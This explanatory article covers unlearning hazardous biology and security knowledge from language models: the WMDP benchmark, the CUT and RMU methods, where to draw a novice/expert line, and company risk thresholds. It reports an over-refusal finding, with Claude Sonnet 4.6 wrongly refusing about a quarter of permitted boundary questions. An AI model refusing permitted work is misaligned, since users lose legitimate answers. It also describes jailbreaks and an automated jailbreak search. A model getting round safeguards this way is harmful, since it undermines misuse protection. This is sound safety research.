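# Keeping a novice's understanding of a subject while removing expert knowledge from a language model

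## What does novice-level knowledge mean for a language model?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text by predicting, a few characters at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models can answer questions on almost any subject, including subjects where detailed knowledge helps people who want to do damage. In computer security, for example, a model should be able to tell a student that ransomware is malicious software (malware) that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment, but it should lack the skill to help someone build an attack. The same problem arises in biology and chemistry, where the stakes are higher.

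One proposal is to change the model so that it knows a hazardous subject about as well as a beginner does, keeping the textbook basics but not the advanced material. This level of knowledge is hard to define, partly because researchers and safety teams don't mean the same thing by "novice".

### How a model holds knowledge, and how to take some away

A language model stores facts in its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. Many weights contribute to a single fact, such as ransomware being malware, and each of them also contributes to many other facts. The model therefore has no list of facts that an engineer could open and edit. When the model reads a sentence, it passes the words through a stack of layers, and each layer uses its weights to turn the previous layer's numbers into new ones. These intermediate numbers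 are called activations, and they change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one question to the next.

Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a small, chosen collection of texts, which shifts the weights slightly. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and to make that assistant refuse harmful requests. Unlearning, which is usually done by fine-tuning, changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea comes from privacy research, where researchers aimed to erase particular records or facts. Erasing a whole field of expertise is a newer and much less clearly defined task.

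An unlearning run usually needs a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) used forget sets of 5,000 passages for biology and 1,000 for computer security, none longer than 700 characters. Training changes how the model responds to the forget set and pushes it to keep its original behaviour on the retain set. Whoever chooses the texts for the two sets therefore also decides what counts as basic or advanced, perhaps without meaning to. If an article in the forget set opens by explaining what a virus is, that explanation becomes material to forget. Gandikota and colleagues also warn that knowledge in these models is often entangled, meaning that two bodies of knowledge share internal structure, so changing one disturbs the other.

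Researchers mostly judge unlearning with two tests. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write questions that are close to hazardous knowledge but don't reveal the most sensitive parts. A model that fails the test probably can't help much with an attack, but one that passes may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects, from law to college biology, and researchers run it before and after unlearning to see what other knowledge the model lost.

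Both tests offer four options per question, so pure guessing scores 25%. In a typical success, Gandikota and colleagues lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 64.4% to 29.7% on the WMDP biology questions, while its MMLU score slipped from 58.5% to 56.6%. These results are consistent with novice-level knowledge but don't establish it, because a beginner and a model with no knowledge of biology could both score near 25% on WMDP. MMLU also covers so many subjects that a collapse in one barely changes the overall score. If every subject counts equally, a fall from 60% to 25% in a single subject lowers the average by about 0.6 of a point.

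### Three meanings of "novice"

The word "novice" usually means a person without training. Safety policy uses it in roughly the same way, for somebody who might attempt something dangerous and wouldn't get far alone. But what such a person can do depends on more than what they already know. An accountant who has never studied computer security but has a search engine and a free weekend will answer a fair number of advanced questions correctly and no longer score like a beginner, despite still having no training.

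Gandikota and colleagues use "novice" to describe a kind of text. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), starts from the model's own estimates of how likely a passage is after different opening lines. One such line is "This text is written by a novice with no knowledge of bioweapons", and another names a specialist. Training then moves the model towards the novice's version. But a model could sound like a novice and still have expert knowledge, just as a professor of virology can write a picture book for six-year-olds without forgetting any virology. The opening line is also a little odd, because a novice usually has some knowledge of the subject. A model that faithfully imitated a writer with none would get the basics wrong too.

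"Novice" can also describe a score profile, in which a model answers most basic questions on a subject correctly and fails most advanced ones. A model that gets 90% of introductory security questions right and 27% of advanced ones fits this profile, but unlike a beginner, it may write as confidently as a textbook. It may also outperform a beginner when given the right document. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Those models lacked the filtered knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt.

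For a model, the score profile is the most workable meaning of "novice level", mainly because anyone with two good sets of questions can check it. Someone still has to decide which questions are basic and how low the score on the advanced ones must be. Chance level may be slightly too strict, since a real beginner can often rule out a silly option or two.

### Refusal, ignorance and gibberish

To an attacker, a novice-level model looks much like several other kinds of unhelpful model. The differences appear when someone asks an easy question or gets around the safeguards.

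| Outcome | Reply to "What is ransomware?" | Reply to an advanced question about attacks | Is the expert knowledge still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice level | Correct | Fluent, but vague or wrong | No, if the removal is genuine |
| Refusal | Usually correct | The model declines | Yes |
| Ignorance of the subject | Vague or wrong | Vague or wrong | No |
| Gibberish | Broken text | Broken text | Hard to tell |

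A refusing model has the knowledge and withholds it, while unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It tends to put a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task brings them back. If unlearning only adds such a wrapper, the model scores like a novice but is much closer to a refusing model.

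When removal goes too far, the model becomes totally ignorant of the subject. It can't answer a student's question about ransomware or tell a patient how a virus spreads. Over-removal, the loss of basic or harmless knowledge along with the intended target, is a matter of degree, so there's no sharp point at which a model goes from novice-level knowledge to none.

Gibberish is the easiest of these outcomes to miss, because multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. Gandikota and colleagues checked for it by having each altered model write about the erased subject, then using a second model to measure how improbable the text was. Higher scores mean less natural text. Zephyr-7B scored 6.0 before any unlearning, 10.9 after ELM, and 24.8 after RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that pushes activations towards a random direction when the hazardous subject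 comes up. Yet the two altered models scored almost the same on the WMDP biology questions, with 29.7% after ELM and 30.5% after RMU.

The fluency measure is also inconclusive. Text from another model, Llama3-8B, scored 4.1 after RMU, better than the original model's 9.1. Repetitive text tends to score well on such measures, so a low score doesn't prove that the model was making sense.

### Why stop at novice level?

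The argument for keeping a model at novice level is that both simpler options have weaknesses. One option is to leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse, and the other is to remove the whole subject.

Users can get around a model's refusals. Li and colleagues cite research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A jailbreak can only bring out knowledge the model still has, so if the knowledge has really been removed, a successful jailbreak gains the attacker very little.

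Removing a whole subject from a model leaves it unable to help people who need that knowledge. Li and colleagues concede that much scientific knowledge, especially in computer security, serves defence as well as attack, and that unlearning it "may harm defenders as much as attackers". They therefore filled WMDP mainly with offensive knowledge and tried to leave out protective knowledge such as biosafety protocols. Restrictions that are too broad have already blocked harmless questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Those blocks stop a model from answering without removing what it knows, but a student with a harmless question gets no answer in either case.

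Keeping a model's knowledge at novice level is supposed to provide the benefits of removing expert knowledge while leaving the model useful to students. But the model becomes nearly useless to people who need a good deal more than the basics, such as junior security analysts and working virologists. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved professionals the unaltered model and everybody else the unlearned one, which helps if somebody can vet the professionals.

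A more basic objection is that the argument assumes the attacker gets the expertise from the model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous material from the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right documents, or a model with a search tool, can partly make up for what is missing from the weights. Limiting a model to novice-level knowledge therefore protects most against people who don't know what to look for, who are a major concern of safety policies.

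### Novices in the developers' risk thresholds

The large AI companies publish frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both base one threshold on what a relatively unskilled person could do with the model's help.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts biological and chemical risks into three tiers. A Tier 1 model adds little to what a search engine provides, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives "novice actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. The framework's tiers for cyberattacks don't mention novices, and the middle one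 covers substantial help to small organisations.

OpenAI (2026) published these tiers in May to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it still treats its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 as the foundation. Under that framework, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The High threshold for biology and chemistry has the same wording about novices. As a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it isn't clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

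Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a little more specific about the person being helped. The version that took effect in July, still listed as current in early December, sets one threshold at significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". A model meets a separate threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

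Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors", so it draws the line by resources, while Anthropic draws it by education. The two companies would therefore disagree about how to classify a wealthy amateur or a biochemist with little money.

All of these documents use "novice" to describe the user, whereas unlearning aims to make the model itself a novice. The two uses are only loosely related. A person with an undergraduate science degree already knows more than the basics, so a model that kept only the basics could teach them little. But the companies' thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it, and uplift depends on the user as well as the model. A low WMDP score makes large uplift less likely but doesn't measure it. Anthropic's plan for its undergraduate-level threshold also doesn't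 depend on making the model a novice. The safeguards it lists include classifiers that guard against misuse, exemptions for trusted users and a continuing search for jailbreaks, all of which leave the expert knowledge in the weights.

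## Where can the line between novice and expert knowledge be drawn?

To keep a model at novice level, someone has to divide the subject into material to keep and material to remove, but subjects have no built-in boundary between the two. A biology degree moves from cells to viruses to laboratory methods in small steps, and two lecturers would probably disagree about where it becomes advanced. Researchers who study hazardous knowledge have mostly sorted it by danger instead of difficulty, hoping that the two roughly coincide.

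### Hazard levels in WMDP

Li and colleagues based WMDP on three colour-coded levels of knowledge. Green knowledge is basic and should stay in the model, like the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. Yellow knowledge is expert material that brings someone closer to a weapon without being one itself, such as advanced virology or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Red knowledge concerns the weapons and attacks themselves, such as an attack on a power grid.

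WMDP contains only yellow questions, because a public list of red ones would help attackers. The plan is to remove red knowledge by removing the yellow knowledge connected to it, so each yellow question needs such a connection. It can cover a precursor, which is an earlier step on the same path. For example, research that makes known pathogens more dangerous comes before the development of new ones. It can also be a neighbour, which is a milder question on the same topic. Questions about obtaining chemicals range from harmless to very sensitive, so the team wrote some near the boundary. Finally, it can cover a component, such as one of the several working parts a cyberweapon needs. The team asked about parts that mainly serve attackers.

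Li and colleagues tested whether removing yellow knowledge also removes red knowledge. While preparing the biology questions, they had set aside 122 as too sensitive to publish. They gave these to two models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, before and after applying Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a method that pushes a model's activations from "expert" towards "novice". Each time, both models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

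The check is weaker than it looks because CUT also lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions, which Li and colleagues describe as introductory, from 52.4% to 22.9%. A model that has lost nearly all its virology will fail any virology question, sensitive or not. The result could therefore mean either that yellow questions track red knowledge closely or that the unlearning method removed the whole subject.

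Not all yellow questions require expert knowledge. In the computer security part of WMDP, 295 of the 2,225 questions come under "background knowledge", and in chemistry 130 of the 412 come under "general knowledge", which covers fundamental facts about the materials. Li and colleagues also say that some biology topics consist mainly of knowledge a low-skilled person could find through routine online sources. A model that fails every yellow question may therefore have fallen below novice level. The team didn't attempt unlearning for chemistry and used those questions only to measure hazards, because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

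### Subject, depth or use

Hazard levels combine several ways to draw the line. A developer can remove knowledge by subject (virology but not cell biology), by depth (research protocols but not textbook material) or by use (attack but not defence). To see how these differ, suppose the developer wants a model to know medicine only as well as a sensible patient does.

| Line | Keeps | Removes | Wrongly removed | Wrongly kept |
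|---|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | Nutrition | Cardiology | Chest pain can be an emergency | The detailed biochemistry of vitamins |
| By depth | Textbook explanations | Clinical procedures | How to give CPR | The hardest chapters of a specialist textbook |
| By use | Healing | Harming | A leaflet's warning about drugs that are dangerous together | Brain surgery |

A line between subjects is the easiest to draw, since libraries and universities have already done most of the sorting. But it puts a field's basics on the same side as its most advanced material. Removing one subject can also damage knowledge of neighbouring ones. Li and colleagues tested CUT on harmless fields, trying to remove international and professional law from Zephyr-7B while keeping the rest of MMLU. The score on the targeted subjects fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but jurisprudence also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing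 economics lowered the econometrics score from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics barely changed the mathematics score, although that was only 34.6% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

In biology, drawing the line by subject also excludes information that patients want. WMDP has 345 questions on viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers adapt to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge their benefits for gene therapy, but think that wide public access to information about them is unlikely to be of much value. Patients about to receive gene therapy might find that information useful.

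Drawing the line by depth comes closest to what "novice level" means. But keeping textbook material and removing protocols conflates difficulty with practicality. CPR is a procedure, yet first-aid courses teach it to beginners in an afternoon, while the theory of how electrical signals spread through heart muscle is difficult and of no use to a bystander. For hazardous subjects, practical detail may matter more than difficulty, in which case the line should separate explanation from instruction rather than basic from advanced knowledge.

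Drawing the line between harmful and harmless uses has the most obvious appeal because it directly targets harm. But much of the same knowledge serves both attack and defence, so its use depends on the person asking. Unlearning changes the model before anyone makes a request, so it can't take into account who is asking or why. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same concept to test whether unlearning can separate them. Removing only harmful uses would also leave all harmless expertise in place, which is fine for safety but doesn't reduce the model's understanding to a novice's.

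The most sensible choice is probably to draw the line by both subject and depth, removing only the deeper knowledge of a narrow, hazardous subject. This would leave most of medicine or biology untouched and confine the hard decisions to a small area.

### From a line to a set of texts

For training, the line has to become a forget set and a retain set, and each way of collecting them shifts it a little.

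Keyword searches take the least effort. For computer security, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with terms such as "network sniffing" and "dynamic analysis". Defenders do both every day, so keywords alone can't separate attackers' knowledge from defenders'. The search terms for the matching retain set included "databases", "operating systems" and "web development". These are general computing topics, so the search didn't specifically aim to preserve the basics of security.

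Li and colleagues eventually trained CUT with a different retain set, general Wikipedia text. CUT worked better when the texts to keep were clearly different from the texts to forget, because otherwise the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. This is a problem for anyone trying to keep novice-level knowledge, since introductory virology is bound to resemble advanced virology.

Research papers are a natural source of expert text for biology, where the forget set consists of the papers used to write the WMDP questions. The papers' introductions also cover some of the basics, which is one reason to sort text in pieces smaller than a whole paper.

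Another option is to have a language model grade each text. Li and colleagues used one to rate the GitHub passages from 0 to 10 and kept only those with a 9 or 10. Under their instructions, a textbook about attacks counted as unrelated if it didn't contain enough detail to carry one out. This attempts to separate texts by depth, or more precisely to separate explanation from instruction. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, graded reports on cyber threats from 0 to 5 by their relevance to attacks. They put reports with a 5 in the forget set and those below 2 in the retain set, and discarded the rest. The two sets are clearly separated, but the difficult cases are among the discarded reports, so the model gets no examples of them. Relevance also isn't the same as difficulty. Lang and colleagues' test has easy and hard questions about attacks, and both count as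 knowledge to forget.

### Textbooks written to be forgotten

The remaining method does deal with readers' levels, but it generates text to forget for all of them. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write the forget set from scratch. Given only the name of a field, the model lists 10 subfields. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. It then turns each of these 800 bullet points into five textbook chapters, for a total of 4,000. The researchers split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

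All four levels go into the forget set. Choosing the longest sentences probably favours the advanced chapters, but plenty of simple material is still included. One published example compares a computer's logs to detailed diaries. Another, from the biosecurity set, describes how tea is part of daily life in many Asian cultures, which is harmless information that a novice would certainly know.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, unlearning with the textbooks damaged basic knowledge about as much as unlearning with the GitHub passages that Li and colleagues had collected, which were chosen for their technical detail. The tests applied three unlearning methods to two models and measured their MMLU computer security scores, which started at 66% and 77%. Across the six combinations, the average afterwards was about 40% with the textbooks and about 36% with the GitHub passages. Five of the six lost a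 lot with either set. The exception was Mistral-7B with RMU, which still scored 64.7% after the textbooks but fell to 28.7% when the researchers left out the bullet-point step. Since the loss was about as bad with the technical texts, the elementary passages in the textbooks probably weren't its main cause.

The reading levels were meant to make the texts more varied, and they may not have been necessary. When Zhu and colleagues removed them from the version without bullet points, the combined score for forgetting and retention changed by less than one point in both biosecurity and computer security. The reading levels could instead be used to divide the texts, with the PhD chapters in the forget set and the elementary and high school chapters in the retain set. The two sets would then cover the same topics and differ mainly in depth. Zhu and colleagues didn't try this, and used general Wikipedia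 text as their retain set. CUT had trouble with similar sets, so this may not work easily, but the texts would cost almost nothing to produce.

### The prerequisite problem

Even a perfect pair of sets could not fully separate novice from expert knowledge, because advanced knowledge often follows from basic knowledge. A model that can reason and knows that the kidneys clear many drugs from the blood will work out that a patient with failing kidneys may need a lower dose, even if training removed every text that says so. It could not work out the exact reduction for a given drug this way, because that figure comes from clinical trials.

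If a model keeps the basics, unlearning can reliably remove only the advanced knowledge that doesn't follow from them, such as measurements, names and the practical tricks that people learn by trial and error. To remove a conclusion that does follow, the developer must remove one of its premises or make the model worse at reasoning. As models improve, less knowledge can be removed, because a better reasoner can derive more from the same basics.

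WMDP relies on the same dependence in the opposite direction. It assumes that red knowledge builds on yellow, so removing yellow knowledge also undermines red. But yellow knowledge also builds on green, so the argument for removing advanced virology also supports removing cell biology, and the only reason to stop is that ordinary people need cell biology. The structure of the subject therefore doesn't supply a line, and drawing one requires weighing the benefits of removing knowledge against the harms.

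It's also unclear how far this dependence holds for language models. A student usually can't master the tenth step of a procedure without the first nine, but a model can memorise a sentence about the tenth step without understanding it. Li and colleagues accept that multiple-choice questions may not distinguish memorised facts from understanding. Some red knowledge could therefore survive after its precursors are removed.

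### Do published risk tiers sort by depth?

In 2026, several groups published schemes for sorting biological information, data or tools by risk. Only one of these schemes comes close to drawing a line between novice and expert knowledge.

That scheme, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), is a set of 542 questions for testing whether models refuse the right things. The top tier has 249 questions on the narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and *BioTIER* recommends that developers remove this material from training data altogether. The middle tier has 149 questions on research with notable potential for misuse, and verified scientists should be able to ask them. A model should always answer the remaining 144 questions. These cover ordinary biology, but 10 of their 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary and cover high-level or commonly known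 information about risky topics such as virology and bioweapons.

The line in those boundary questions is mostly one of depth, since the topic is the same on both sides and only the level of detail changes. However, the restricted tiers also contain questions that need only basic knowledge to ask, because a beginner can ask for something dangerous.

Current models do not draw this line reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, refused 96.4% of the restricted questions but answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones. Its mistaken refusals clustered near the boundary between the two. The model may well have been able to answer those questions, but the refusals show that a safeguard can detect a risky topic and still misclassify the depth of the question.

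The other schemes use different criteria. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Above it, the level depends on which kinds of virus the data describe and which properties an AI system could learn from them, such as how easily a virus spreads. The levels don't depend on the reader's expertise, and a beginner couldn't interpret a raw genetic sequence anyway. The scheme is mainly for specialised models that train on biological data. Jassi Pannu, one of its authors, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern wasn't off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) bases access on how risky a tool is and whether the user has a legitimate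 purpose, so it doesn't classify knowledge.

The data levels face a version of the prerequisite problem. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data, so that restricting data on dangerous properties restricts the matching abilities. But they point out that several models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. They write that the framework will need revision if models can generalise that well from the lower levels.

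### Who decides, and do they agree?

So far, the researchers who build the tests have mostly drawn these lines. For WMDP, at least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. Any question that an expert flagged as sensitive was removed, and two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. For BioTIER, 15 specialists with PhDs wrote the questions, and SecureBio, the organisation behind it, developed the tiers with several partners, including the think tank RAND. Every question needed consensus approval. Marshall and colleagues still concede that the thresholds involve subjective judgement.

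Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent public body, the Pathogen Data Board, to decide instead. The Board would include experts in biology, AI, law and ethics, and would write clear rules. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal against them. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research policy for vague standards, such as asking scientists what a study is "reasonably anticipated" to produce. Their own definitions of the restricted levels use the same phrase, and they leave it to the Board to make those definitions more objective. It is fair to leave that work to the Board, but the repeated phrase shows how hard it is to write a precise rule, even for people who have set out to do so.

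There is wide agreement that some line should exist. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, report that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent the misuse of AI systems in biology. It is much harder to say how far experts agree on where the line should be. A consensus rule hides disagreement because it keeps questions that divide the reviewers out of the test. Kale and Harris do report agreement between their two annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.81 for identifying concepts with both harmful and harmless uses, and 0.88 for checking the harmless examples. Those scores are high, but agreement between two people about how a concept can be used is weak evidence that a larger group would agree about how advanced a piece of knowledge is.

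Some of the disagreement is about values, and more data won't settle it, because the acceptable level of risk is "not fixed by nature" (*BioSecBench-Refusal*, 2026). But what a novice knows is a factual question, and researchers could answer much of it by giving the test questions to beginners. WMDP and BioTIER rely on specialists, who are often poor judges of what other people find obvious.

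## Can a model's internal activations be moved towards a novice's?

A forget set determines which texts an unlearning method works on, but not how the model should treat them afterwards. Li and colleagues proposed CUT in March 2024 to give the model "a novice-like level of hazardous knowledge", and they seem to have been the first to state this goal explicitly. CUT trains the model to change its activations, on the theory that they hold some trace of how knowledgeable the model is supposed to be and that training can shift this trace towards ignorance.

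### The novice-minus-expert direction

To find the trace, Li and colleagues give the original model two prompts, "You are a novice at X" and "You are an expert at X". X is a keyword such as "penetration testing" (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They record the activations for each prompt at one chosen layer and subtract one list from the other:

h = old("You are a novice at X") − old("You are an expert at X")

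Here "old" means the original model's activations. Whatever the two prompts share, including most of the subject, should largely cancel out, leaving h, a direction from the expert prompt's activations to the novice prompt's.

Each keyword gives its own direction. Computer security has six keywords, including "malware analysis" and "reverse engineering", and the biology keywords are the names of WMDP's question categories. Training picks one of these directions at random for each batch of texts.

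CUT then trains a copy of the model, whose activations are "new" in the formulas below. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and CUT's loss has two parts:

Forget loss = average over forget texts f of ‖new(f) − (old(f) + c · h)‖²

Retain loss = average over retain texts r of ‖new(r) − old(r)‖²

Total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists. The forget loss is zero when every forget text produces its old activations plus c times the novice direction. The retain loss is zero when the retain texts' activations haven't changed. The number c sets how far to push the forget texts' activations in the novice direction, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else.

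Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer and update only the MLP blocks in that layer and the two before it. They regard MLPs as the place where the model stores knowledge. All later layers keep their original weights but receive the changed activations.

### One training step with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the expert prompt produces (4, 1) and the novice prompt produces (3, 3), so h is (−1, 2). If a forget text produces (5, 2) and c is 2, its target is (5, 2) + 2 × (−1, 2) = (3, 6).

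Before training, the copy is identical to the original, so it also produces (5, 2). The forget loss is (5 − 3)² + (2 − 6)² = 20, and the retain loss is 0. If one update moves the activations for the forget text a fifth of the way to their target, to (4.6, 2.8), the forget loss drops to 12.8.

The same weights also process the retain texts, so the activations for one of those texts shift too, say from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.2), which makes the retain loss 0.05. With α at 7, the total loss is 13.15, down from 20. With α at 5,000, it is 262.8, and the next updates would mostly reverse the shift in the retain text's activations. Li and colleagues used 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, after trying a range of values for each.

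### Scores close to guessing

Li and colleagues tested CUT on both models and compared it with three older methods on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB trains a copy to disagree with the original model on the forget texts and agree with it elsewhere. SSD weakens the weights that matter more for the forget texts than for the retain texts. LLMU is a method for language models. In their results table, the first three columns are percentages of correct answers, and MT-Bench is GPT-4's grade for the model's conversation quality.

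| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

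CUT did much better than the other methods, but the comparison was a bit uneven because SCRUB and SSD come from image classification, and SCRUB is known to do badly without most of the relevant training data. SCRUB's scores are also uncertain, since a fuller table in the same paper lists its MT-Bench score as 1.43 instead of 7.09. CUT's damage was fairly selective. Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP chemistry questions, which CUT didn't target, fell only from 44.2% to 40.5%.

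CUT looks less successful as a way to produce a novice. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a four-option question, a score of 65.5% implies that it can answer about 54% of the questions without guessing. A score of 29.3% implies about 6%, and 24.9% implies none.

A real novice would probably know a few of the answers. A beginner who knew all the background questions in the computer security part and guessed the rest would score about 35%, and one who knew only half of them would score about 30%. Zephyr-7B scored 24.9% after CUT, which is closer to the score from guessing every answer than to a beginner's. It had also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

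Li and colleagues nevertheless counted the low scores as a success, reporting in their announcement of CUT that it brings WMDP performance down to "random chance". That is a reasonable target for removing hazardous knowledge, but it is different from matching the novice described in the prompt.

### What does the novice direction encode?

Li and colleagues describe h as representing "the absence of knowledge" of the keyword, but the subtraction captures every difference between the two prompts. Besides knowing less than experts, novices hedge, ask questions and use simpler words. So h could encode the difference between the words "novice" and "expert", or just a manner of speaking, which a model can adopt without losing any knowledge.

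Choosing the keyword at random also makes the direction less specific. When the target keeps changing, a squared-distance loss is smallest at the average of the targets, so CUT in effect pushes activations along the average of its directions. Averaging partly cancels the components specific to each keyword and leaves the shared "novice" component. The activations for a text about viral vectors therefore probably move more towards general inexperience than towards ignorance of viral vectors.

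One result suggests that CUT does more than change the model's tone. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct answers to WMDP questions from the model's activations. After CUT, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. If the model had only adopted a beginner's style, the probes should still have found the answers easily. But this test doesn't separate the direction of the push from its size, and a large enough push in any direction might also hide the answers from a linear probe.

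### Fifty times the difference

Li and colleagues set c to 50, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of imitating a novice. Adding h once to the expert prompt's activations gives the novice prompt's activations. Adding it 50 times overshoots them by 49 times the distance between the two sets of activations.

In the two-number example, the forget text at (5, 2) would get a target of (−45, 102), while the novice prompt sits at (3, 3). The target is about 20 times as long as the text's original activations (the length of a list of activations is its distance from zero). These numbers are invented, and how extreme the real targets are depends on how far apart the two prompts' activations were. If the gap were a tenth of the activations' usual length, the push would be five times the usual length. An ordinary prompt about a novice seems unlikely to produce anything similar.

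However, the loss only sets a target, and training may stop well before the activations reach it. Li and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000 updates, and a large α limits how much the model changes. The activations may therefore have moved by much less than 50 times the gap.

The altered model's writing suggests that its activations moved a long way. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks on Yi-34B, using one biology question and one computer security question. The search jailbroke the original model within 50 steps, while the version altered with CUT was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The search adds strings of nonsense to the question, which may have made the output worse, but a novice who didn't know the answer could still say so coherently.

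A large c also removes a potential advantage of CUT. CUT adds the same amount to every forget text, which preserves the differences between texts, so the later layers could in principle still distinguish an easy question from a hard one. But models like these rescale activations at the start of each layer, so the direction of the activations matters most. Suppose a second forget text starts at (1, 4). The two texts begin 54 degrees apart, and after a push of 50 times h they are less than 1.5 degrees apart. The later layers would have to detect the remaining difference in a very faint signal.

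### From a novice to a random direction

When Li and colleagues introduced CUT, they wrote that steering with these directions is "more precise than controlling towards a generic direction". Later versions of the paper replaced CUT with RMU, which steers towards a generic direction. The version published at a 2024 conference presents RMU as the main method, and its WMDP has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157.

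RMU keeps the retain loss and changes the forget loss:

Forget loss = average over forget texts f of ‖new(f) − c · u‖²

The direction u is a vector of random numbers, scaled to length 1. RMU sets it once, before training, and keeps it fixed. The target no longer includes the old activations, so it is the same for every forget text, and no part of the formula represents a novice.

Li and colleagues also changed their explanation of the method. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they attribute the forgetting to longer activations on the forget texts rather than to any specific direction. If that is right, they didn't need to look for a novice direction, since a random one can lengthen the activations just as well. But Li and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RMU works, not as a reason for dropping CUT, so the novice direction may have done worse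 in their tests or simply no better.

Their published results suggest that CUT is no better than RMU. Li and colleagues repeated their tests on physics, law and economics with RMU. Averaged over the three fields, the score on the targeted subjects fell to 24.7% with CUT and 27.4% with RMU, while overall MMLU fell from 58.6% to 54.5% with CUT and 55.5% with RMU. CUT lowered both scores slightly more than RMU did, which could easily be due to the choice of settings.

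RMU also removes more of what a novice needs. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits RMU's forget loss into the distance from the forget texts' average activation to the target and the spread of their activations around that average. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the activations as a group towards the target and squeezes them into a single point.

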